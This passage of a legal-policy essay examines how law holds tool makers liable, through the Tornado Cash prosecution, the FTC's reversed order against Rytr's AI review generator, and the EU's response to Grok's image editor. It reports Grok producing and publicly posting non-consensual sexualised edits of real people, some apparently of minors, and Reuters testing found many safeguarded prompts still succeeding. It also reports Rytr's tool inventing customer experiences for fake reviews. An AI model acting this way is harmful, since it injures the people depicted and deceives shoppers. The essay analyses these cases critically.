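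The network charges a fee for each transaction, including withdrawals, and a new wallet has no ether to pay it. If the user sends ether from her old wallet, she reveals the link between the two wallets that she wanted to hide. Third parties called relayers pay the fee for her and deduct it, plus a charge of their own, from the withdrawal. They never hold her deposit.

### What the founders could still change

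In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony". After that, nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools. The founders then created a token called TORN, whose holders could vote on some of the remaining features. Relayers had to lock up TORN to join an official registry. Token holders who had locked their TORN into the voting system received a small fee from most withdrawals made through relayers.

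| Part | What it does | Who could change it after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Take deposits and release them to whoever has the key | Nobody |
| Relayer registry | Lists relayers and collects a fee from them | Token holders, by vote |
| Website | Lets people use the pools without writing their own software | The founders |

Prosecutors concentrated on the website. They calculated that the founders changed it about 250 times between February 2020 and August 2022, and that at least 96% of users reached the mixer through it, according to CoinDesk's *Judge Should Not Acquit Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm, Prosecutors Argue* (2025). The defence had a better argument about the relayer registry. Its expert, the economist Stephanie Hurder, testified that the founders had no direct role in choosing relayers and either lacked the votes to control decisions or did not always use them, as Blockworks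 reported from the trial.

If the founders had closed the website, the pools would have kept running, and a skilled hacker could still have sent instructions to them directly. But fewer people would have used the pools, which would probably have made it harder for thieves to hide. If 96% of 1,000 depositors had stayed away, 40 would have remained, and an observer's chance of correctly guessing which depositor had made a withdrawal would have risen from one in 1,000 to one in 40. The real effect would have been smaller, because anyone could copy the website's code and some users would have found another way in.

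### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022 the US government put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) puts the total laundered through it since 2019 at more than $7 billion. That includes over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation run by the North Korean state, and at least $7.8 million from a theft six days before the sanctions. The department said Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls.

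Prosecutors later used a much lower figure, more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The Treasury's total appears to count nearly everything that passed through the mixer, lawful or not. L33tz, in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*, puts the illicit share at about 10% of the volume. That is a high share for a financial service, but it also means that most of the money had no known connection to crime.

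Six users sued. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. The government relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the users argued that a pool contract is nobody's property.

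The appeals court agreed on 26 November 2024. Willett reasoned that property can be owned, and that an owner has at least some power to control it and exclude others. Nobody has that power over the pools. The Treasury pointed out that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and someone who uses an unchangeable pool is dealing only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. A service involves human effort, and Willett considered the pools more like a tool that runs only when a user makes a deposit or presents a key.

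The court also recognised that the sanctions were poorly targeted. North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money because the pools kept running, while Almeida and Vitale faced penalties for using them. A stranger could even expose someone to liability by sending them ether through the mixer without their consent.

But the ruling has the awkward effect that a developer who keeps the power to fix a program leaves it open to sanctions, while giving up that power may protect it. (Developers also can't take back an AI model's weights once they publish them.) Willett acknowledged the real-world downsides and left it to Congress to update the statute. He also limited the decision to unchangeable contracts. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and its reasoning gives much less protection to contracts that somebody can still disconnect.

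The Treasury's sanctions office took Tornado Cash off its list on 21 March 2025 but kept Semenov on it (OFAC, 2025). Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) reports that the Treasury cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. The government then argued that the users' lawsuit was moot. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the users still wanted a judgment and objected that the Treasury could not avoid one by delisting the mixer. Neither the delisting nor the dispute over the lawsuit settled whether the founders had committed crimes.

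### The charges against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. The IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023) lists three counts. Conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions each carry a maximum of 20 years in prison, and conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business carries a maximum of five. Storm was arrested in Washington state, while Semenov remained at large.

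Prosecutors narrowed the licensing count before trial. The law behind it covers businesses that lack a required state licence, fail to register with the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, or transmit money they know comes from crime. In April 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, told prosecutors to stop charging the licensing and registration offences in cryptocurrency cases. The following month the New York prosecutors dropped their claim that Storm had failed to register but kept the claim about criminal money, as Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025) explains.

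Prosecutors were now accusing Storm of running an unlicensed business while no longer claiming that he needed a licence. L33tz reports that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, remarked on the "craziness" of how the charge looked. The prosecutors reasonably answered that if only registered businesses could commit the offence, a business could move unlimited criminal money and escape this part of the law by not registering. But the change made the trial stranger. White points out in *The Tornado Cash case* that the government had to criticise Storm for lacking safeguards without citing any regulation that required them.

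### What the jury heard

According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), neither the prosecution nor the defense disputed that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he came to know criminals were using the mixer, or that some people used it legitimately. They disagreed about whether he had willingly joined in the crimes.

Prosecutors had good evidence about the founders' conduct in the spring of 2022, after hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a network used by the online game Axie Infinity. The FBI publicly attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group. Storm kept the service running, and hundreds of millions of dollars from the theft passed through it, some of it after the FBI's statement. The founders added a filter and announced that they were complying with sanctions, but the indictment alleges that they agreed in private chats that the filter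 would not work. A filter that checks depositors' addresses against a list of sanctioned wallets is easy to evade, because a thief can move the money to a new wallet first.

The jury also saw messages in which Storm called reports of hackers using the mixer "advertising", and photographs of the founders in T-shirts showing a washing machine. The defence called the shirts a joke and said that many other messages showed no pleasure in the hackers' business, according to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash trial is now in the jury's hands*. Defence lawyer David Patton conceded that privacy had made the software "extremely useful to criminals".

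The evidence about money is less clear. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds* that the founders cashed out more than $12 million. Patton replied that Storm's money came from selling TORN, that the developers took no cut of laundered funds, and that the token lost value when news of criminal use came out. Heavier use of the mixer probably raised the token's price, while publicity about crime lowered it, so the founders had financial reasons both to want criminals' deposits and to fear news of them.

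Some of the prosecution's evidence was poor. The indictment quoted a message asking how someone would go about "cashing out 600 mil" and attributed it to Pertsev, but he had only forwarded it from a journalist. The first witness was a woman who had lost about $250,000 to a scam and had asked Tornado Cash for help. According to White, independent investigators retraced her money and concluded that it had probably never reached the mixer. A government agent linked her money to the mixer with an accounting method that treats the last money into a wallet as the first money out, but admitted under cross-examination that this did not prove the hacker had moved her money there. Another witness, a convicted hacker, said he had never communicated or conspired with the founders (Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case*).

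These mistakes weakened the story of the individual victim more than the central allegation, because the defence accepted that Storm knew criminals were using the mixer.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count and could not agree on the other two. It gave no reasons, but a plausible explanation is that the money-transmitting count depended heavily on what Storm knew, while the other two required jurors to decide whether he had agreed to help launderers and sanctioned hackers.

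Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three counts at the end of September 2025. She heard arguments on 9 April 2026 but had not ruled by 25 August, when she moved the retrial on the two deadlocked counts to 26 April 2027, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports. If she rejects the motion, Storm faces up to five years in prison for his existing conviction and a retrial on charges that carry up to 40 more. If she grants it, prosecutors must appeal or give up, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

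### Publishing software or running a service

The government's case is strongest where it doesn't depend on the pools. In their reply to Storm's motion, prosecutors wrote that the trial had "decisively disproven" his claim that Tornado Cash was only a set of unchangeable pools (DL News' *Prosecutors continue to pursue Roman Storm despite DOJ guidance*). He and his partners ran the website, paid for infrastructure and promoted the service. They learned of a specific theft by a specific group while the stolen money was still arriving, and they could then have closed the site or tried a better filter. Giving up control of the pools in 2020 is a weak excuse for what they did in 2022 with the parts they still controlled.

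The defence calls this a "negligence theory" and argues that knowing about bad actors and failing to take sufficient measures against them is not enough for a crime. Storm's lawyers pointed Failla to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, which requires intent for contributory copyright liability. Prosecutors answered that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's (The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges*). *Cox* is a civil copyright case and does not bind Failla here, but it would be odd to require less for sending a software developer to prison than for making an internet company pay damages. The argument helps Storm more with the deadlocked counts than with his money-transmitting conviction, because Congress wrote a knowledge requirement into that offence.

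Roman Storm's better argument against his conviction is that he did not transmit anyone's money. DLA Piper (2024) explains that the original charge depended on treating the founders and the relayers as partners in one business. Prosecutors later argued that the Tornado Cash service transfers the funds in every withdrawal. But the founders could not move any deposits, and FinCEN's 2019 guidance was widely understood to exempt services that never hold customers' funds. In a case about another mixer, Samourai Wallet, senior FinCEN staff told the same prosecutors' office that not holding customers' keys strongly suggested that the mixer was not a money services business.

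Failla did not let Storm bring up FinCEN at trial, and on custody she said that "a control requirement is not in the statute". She may be right about the text, but it is harsh to convict someone of running a certain kind of business when the responsible regulator might not have classified it that way. Storm has also pointed out that Chainalysis, a tracing company that helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. This suggests that a company with expertise in financial crime did not consider the work obviously illegal, though it is not evidence of Storm's own intentions.

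Storm's lawyers also make a free speech argument. American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and the lawyers say convicting him would make publishing decentralised software a crime. The prosecutors say they object to what the code did, not to anything it expressed. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, an industry group, worries that lawful work could become criminal once enough criminals use the result. That would be a serious danger if the case were only about the pools. A programmer who had written and published them and walked away in 2020 would have a much stronger defence than Storm, who was still running the website two years later.

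### The Dutch case and the proposed protections

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He has appealed (The Block's *Trial starts for Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm in New York*).

Pertsev was therefore convicted of laundering, the subject of one of the two counts on which Storm's jury deadlocked. Differences in law and procedure could explain some of the contrast. Professional judges decide Dutch criminal cases, so there is no jury to deadlock. Dutch law also treats a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as intending it. A developer who sees stolen money arriving and carries on is at much greater risk of conviction under that rule than under American conspiracy law, which requires an agreement to commit the crime.

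American prosecutors have become more cautious about new cases. Blanche's memo said that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator". In August 2025, after Storm's conviction, the acting head of its criminal division, Matthew Galeotti, said that the department would not approve new money-transmitting charges against a third party without custody and control of users' assets if the software was "truly decentralised" and only automated transactions between users. He added that other charges might still be appropriate if there was criminal intent.

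Galeotti's statement describes the pools well, but it is arguable whether it covers someone who also runs the website. It is also only a policy, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it did not stop the department from pursuing Storm.

Members of Congress have proposed more durable protection. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would stop regulators from treating developers as money transmitters merely for writing software or providing infrastructure, as long as the developers cannot move users' assets on their own. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025 as part of the CLARITY Act, a wider bill on cryptocurrency markets. Another 2025 bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would amend the criminal statute to include the control requirement that Failla would not read into it.

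Under a test based on control of funds, as under the *Sony* test for video recorders, a developer can know where they stand on the day of release. But the test leaves out everything else a developer may control. Someone running a website like Storm's could know that a thief was using it, be able to block him, and still not count as a money transmitter. Prosecutors would then have to rely on laundering and sanctions charges, on which Storm's first jury could not agree.

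## Rytr: an AI writing tool and fake reviews

Rytr, an American company, ran its AI writing tool on its own website, so unlike the founders of Tornado Cash, it could change or switch off any part of its product. One feature wrote customer reviews. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, charged that the feature was unlawful, and Rytr agreed not to sell anything like it for 20 years. A year later the FTC decided that the facts it had alleged did not amount to a violation. It cited no new facts about the product, but it had different commissioners and new instructions from the White House.

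### What users typed and what the tool added

Rytr's subscribers could choose from 43 "use cases", such as emails, story plots and search advertisements. From April 2021 they could also choose "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few words, and received up to three drafts to copy and post anywhere. For $29 a month she could generate unlimited text.

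The drafts contained details that the user had not supplied. The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr reproduces several sessions, including these three:

| Name the user typed | Title the user typed | Some of what the tool added |
|---|---|---|
| "this product" | "dog shampoo" | The reviewer's dog sheds less and has a shinier coat |
| "this roofing contractor" | "roof damage repair" | The contractor dealt with the insurance paperwork |
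| "this roofing company near me" | "called them for roof inspection" | The reviewer is a roofer who has used the company for over two years |

In another session, a user entered the name of a replica Gucci canvas bag, and the tool praised its scratch-resistant hard shell.

Most of these statements could be true for some customers. A roofer, for example, could truthfully post the roofer's review. But the software had no information about the customer's job, dog or roof, so it could only be right by luck. Users could set the creativity level as low as "none", but the FTC did not specify which setting had produced its examples, so it is unclear how much invention a careful user could have avoided.

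### The 2024 complaint and the ban

The FTC announced the case in September 2024 with several others about AI, some against companies selling tools that could, in its words, "turbocharge deception". Three commissioners voted for the complaint, while Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

The majority relied on Rytr's own records. Since the feature's launch, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000 and 630 more than 100. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in 13 named cities. It is hard to think of an honest reason why a third generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of one every 68 seconds.

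These accounts do not show how most people used the feature. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. Because subscriptions cost no more than $29 a month, that implies an average of at least 10,900 paying subscriptions. The 630 accounts were therefore probably a small minority of customers. The FTC did not report how many others had used the review feature, or how often.

The majority still concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. It accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Consumer Reports (2024), commenting on the proposed settlement, also described the product as designed to create unlimited reviews from limited input. It said fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences for violators, including platforms that tolerate or facilitate abuse.

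Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it from selling or promoting any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. The order required no payment, and it apparently would have let Rytr keep a general drafting feature that would write a review on request. The ban had little effect on Rytr at first because, as Holyoak (2024) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, the company had withdrawn the review feature before the FTC announced the case. She was more worried about other companies, which study such settlements and may change their products for fear of being next.

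### Three ways to supply the means of deception

The "means and instrumentalities" doctrine began with a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. A manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, so the manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held the manufacturer responsible because it had given the shops a means of defrauding their customers.

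On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr ban. Ferguson was by then its chairman, and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they recognised at least three situations in which the doctrine can apply and found that the complaint described none of them.

A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they then use on consumers. The two commissioners wrote that nobody had accused Rytr itself of creating such material, which is hard to accept because the 2024 majority had alleged that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews" and had quoted examples. Their stronger objection was that the majority had not identified one false review that a customer had actually used. A draft about a dog's shiny coat deceives nobody while only the user has seen it, because she knows whether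 she has a dog. Under *Winsted Hosiery*, a customer's knowledge of the falsehood does not excuse the supplier. But the clothing labels in that case were false when they left the factory, while the truth of a draft review usually depends on who posts it.

A supplier can also be liable for selling an inherently deceptive product. For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punchboards, gambling boards custom-made for shops to run illegal lotteries. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that a product with a legitimate use cannot be inherently deceptive. They added that the FTC had acknowledged such a use in its complaint, creating an editable first draft of a review. But the paragraph they cited states only that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. Elsewhere, the majority had expressly denied that the feature had any significant legitimate use.

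Customers could still plausibly have used the tool to write first drafts of honest reviews. Holyoak imagined a dog owner who reads in her draft that the shampoo has reduced shedding, realises that her dog is shedding more, and writes that instead. The majority offered no evidence that customers did not use the tool this way. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that he might have supported the complaint if the feature had no legitimate use.

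The argument also depends on whether one judges Rytr's whole product or only the review feature. The judge in the NVIDIA case considered the company's download scripts separately from the rest of its toolkit. On that approach, Rytr could not defend the review feature by pointing out that its product also writes emails and story plots. Earlier FTC guidance was even stricter. The agency warned companies against selling a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its only purpose, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI Designed to Deceive*. Under that guidance, showing that the feature could produce an honest draft would not have been a complete defense.

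Finally, a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to deceive. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), an appeals court held a clockmaker liable after it licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. This rule is stricter for suppliers than the copyright rule in *Cox*, under which knowledge alone is not enough. Ferguson and Meador accepted that the volume of reviews came closest to meeting the *Waltham* rule. But they objected that the majority had never alleged that customers published the reviews, let alone that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were deceiving anyone.

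The FTC could have built a much stronger case on this point. The 39,200 reviews of replica goods were in Rytr's records, and anyone who looked at that account would have had reason to suspect fraud. Rytr could have closed the account without affecting other customers. The FTC had the text of some drafts and could have searched for them online. If it had evidence, it could also have alleged that Rytr's staff had noticed the heaviest accounts or received complaints about them. Instead, the majority argued that the feature was unlawful regardless of who used it. A case about the heaviest users might also have produced a better remedy, such as a limit of 100 reviews a month, which few honest customers would reach.

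### The unfairness test

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it meets three conditions:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

The 2024 majority argued that fake reviews take sales from honest businesses and lead people to waste money, and that shoppers cannot tell them from real ones. Ferguson and Meador found that the majority had not adequately alleged any injury or shown that the harm outweighed the benefits, though they did not dispute that shoppers would struggle to avoid the harm.

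They asked for a lot of evidence of injury. The statute requires only that harm be likely, and someone who generates 83,000 reviews of moving companies probably intends to use some of them. But the FTC was banning a whole feature for 20 years, and it should have been able to find at least one published review to support its inference.

On benefits, they pointed out that the majority itself had said the tool produced reviews quickly and with little effort. That doesn't prove much, because speed helps a fraudster as well as an honest customer, and people who read reviews benefit only if the reviews are accurate. Holyoak argued more convincingly that some customers would never write a review without help, and that their honest reviews are useful to other shoppers. Neither she nor the majority had figures for how many such reviews Rytr's tool had produced.

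### Pencils, printers and neutral tools

In his dissent, Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper, printers, computers, word processors and billboards, since someone could use any of them to deceive. The FTC repeated this comparison in 2025. It is a good argument against the view that the mere possibility of misuse makes a tool unlawful.

The pencil comparison describes Rytr's feature poorly, because a pencil contributes no words. For a fraudster who needs thousands of reviews, inventing varied and believable details is a large part of the work, and Rytr's tool did it. A pencil maker also has no record of what people write. Two other items on Ferguson's original list, "online advertising space" and "professional printing services", are much closer to Rytr, but the FTC left them out when it quoted him in 2025. A print shop that receives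 an order for 39,200 customer reviews of replica handbags has reason to ask what they are for, and Ferguson accepted that a supplier with reason to know of a customer's deception can be liable.

Ferguson warned that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it, and that this would threaten free speech. The ban avoided most of that danger by covering only services dedicated to reviews or promoted for writing them. The comparison to Word works better for a general chatbot, which will write a review if asked but is not sold for that purpose.

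A dedicated feature is not deceptive merely because it is dedicated, since plenty of honest people want help with writing a review. Rytr's version was less neutral because it asked for almost no facts and then made up a customer's experience. A more careful design would ask what the customer bought and what happened, and leave gaps where she gave no answer. She would still save most of the time, while a fraudster would have to invent the details himself. But a careless design is not necessarily unlawful. Even in *Grokster*, the lack of filters would not have been enough on its own to show bad intent. (The EU has since taken a different approach to AI tools that make intimate images.)

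### The White House directive and later FTC cases

The reversal followed from the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to implement the plan. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in the previous 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

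The FTC returned to the case because of the directive, but Ferguson had made the legal argument more than a year earlier, under the previous administration. The commissioners considered the burden on Rytr undue mainly because they thought it had broken no law, so their finding about innovation adds little to Ferguson's argument. No court has reviewed either decision, since Rytr consented to both the ban and its removal. A future commission could return to the 2024 view.

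The FTC is still pursuing fake reviews. According to Hogan Lovells, on the day it set the ban aside, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. In May 2026 it used the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine again, in cases against Cox Media Group (a different company from the internet provider) and two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, over a service called "Active Listening". The companies told small businesses that AI could identify likely customers from conversations near people's smart devices, but they were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

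According to the FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift, the firm supplied Cox Media Group with sales language such as "Where do you want us to listen?" and ghost-wrote its replies to sceptical customers. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) finalised the settlements in August. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first use of the doctrine since the Rytr reversal, and a traditional one, because the two firms wrote the deceptive material themselves. Because Active Listening did not listen to anyone, the case gives little guidance about tools that work as described.

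*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that the FTC still acts against false claims about AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do. Ferguson still puts responsibility on the person who gives a tool its instructions. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson repeated this view in September 2026 when discussing AI agents, and insisted that "audit trails tell the real story". An AI provider's logs could therefore become the main evidence of what it had reason to know about a customer. Rytr's logs showed one account generating a review of replica goods about once a minute for a month.

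## Grok's image editor and the EU rule that followed

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman, ask the chatbot Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and have the result posted publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and had built it into X, which Musk also controls. The image editor was a general-purpose tool that could just as easily remove a stranger from a holiday photo. Users chose the target by selecting a picture and the harmful use by typing a short request. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, they used ordinary photos posted online, and the people shown included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

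The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most detailed count. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the eleven days from 29 December 2025, and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower measure and estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

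The figure for children, 23,000, is less precise than the total because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, or one in 200. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. The group's count also included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Because the group did not see the prompts, it could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, or whether anyone had consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the legal definition is narrower than the group's.

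### Who xAI held responsible, and what it changed

X first responded through its safety account, which warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). This position has some merit, because the users chose the victims and knew what they were asking for, and many were probably committing offences. But Grok drew the pictures and published them from its own account, and the company could see every request and refuse it. The EU's protection for hosts covers material that users provide, so it fits such pictures poorly.

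xAI then restricted the editor in stages. On 9 January it limited image requests made in posts on X to paying subscribers, but people could still use Grok's separate app and website for free. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. It also promised to block such images elsewhere in its products in countries where they are illegal.

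Reuters reporters tested these changes with clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. In a test this small, the fall could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or very similar prompts, so the necessary safeguards were already in use elsewhere. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

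Vergnolle attributes the failure partly to staffing. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. She also cites a lawsuit that accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". The accusation is unproved, but the Reuters comparison supports it.

### The investigations

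Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. These duties suit a social network better than an image generator. Ofcom said in February that it was not investigating xAI over the standalone Grok service, because the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. Ofcom (2026) still described the X case as an investigation on 14 October.

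The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it even if X might argue that Grok is a separate product. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

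California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. He relied on state laws against child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and unfair business practices. One, a civil law on sexual deepfakes, also covers people who knowingly help others make them, which makes it stricter than the copyright rule in *Cox*. The letter did not establish that xAI had broken the law.

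None of the three authorities needs to prove that xAI wanted the images. But the British and European cases concern how a platform manages risk and illegal content, so neither law would have done much about a small website that creates such images and sends them privately to customers.

### British offences for users and toolmakers

Britain also used criminal law. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Asking someone else to create one is a separate offence. Parliament had approved both offences in 2025, and ministers brought them into force after the Grok episode. Earlier law focused on sharing, so someone who made such an image and kept it to themselves might not have committed an offence. The new offences apply to the choice a user makes when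 using the tool, before any image is shared.

Further offences apply to toolmakers. On 15 October the Home Office issued police guidance on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Prosecuting suppliers could be more efficient than prosecuting each of their customers, since a single tool can serve thousands of people. Platforms have separate duties to stop the images from spreading, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to put the necessary measures in place.

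### What Article 5 now prohibits

The EU's response applied to AI products themselves. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in early February that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries backing a ban. Legislators added the ban to a package of amendments already under way to simplify the AI Act. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that they reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The package became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

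The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds two practices to the list of prohibitions in Article 5. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that do the same with child sexual abuse material. A provider, the party that puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the rule in either of two situations:

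1. Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Producing it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system is built or presented, a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The AI Act bases intended purpose partly on a provider's instructions and advertising, much as the Supreme Court did in *Grokster*. The second situation requires no bad intent, and a general editor's many lawful uses do not protect its provider as they can under the *Sony* test. A lack of filters can be decisive under Article 5, unlike in *Grokster*, once the harm is foreseeable and reproducible.

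The AI Act treats misuse as "reasonably foreseeable" if it may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour. After January 2026, no provider of a photo editor can plausibly claim it didn't expect people to try to use the tool to undress someone in a picture.

The regulation does not define "reproducible". The word presumably excludes a freak result that nobody could obtain again, but the output of image models is partly random and the regulation sets no success rate. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests to undress someone, and each attempt is independent. A user who tries once has a 1% chance of getting an image, but one who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting at least one. If the provider suspends accounts after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the user opens another account. The same filter therefore leaves the outcome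 reproducible for a patient user without the suspension rule, but much less so with it.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limit the ban on intimate material to realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of intimate parts. These parts include the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The body must look realistic but the setting need not, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon but not a cartoon. It does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts.

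The rule does not cover a picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. Many of the images counted in January were probably of this kind, so a future Grok could produce them without breaching Article 5. A transparent bikini is a harder case because the recitals do not mention see-through fabric, but a picture that shows intimate parts should be covered. The rule also does not cover changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture if the change makes it no more revealing or explicit.

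A deployer, the party that uses a system professionally, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making prohibited material. An advertising agency may use a badly protected editor to retouch car photographs and is not liable if the editor produces a nude by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager at home who uses an editor to undress a classmate in a photo is therefore not a deployer, and neither were most of the people who gave Grok such instructions in January. Their conduct is left to national criminal law.

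### Which safeguards are enough

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others. The recitals list measures that could help:

| Safeguard | What it does | What happens to it in a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes unsuitable images before training | Remains, but a user can train the model further |
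| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Remains, but further training can undo it |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Give the model standing instructions and limit what it returns | User can remove them |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Check a request when the user makes it | User can remove them |
| Content classification and filtering | Check images for prohibited content | User can remove them |
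| Usage restrictions | Limit who may use a feature, or for what | Remain in the licence, but are hard to enforce |
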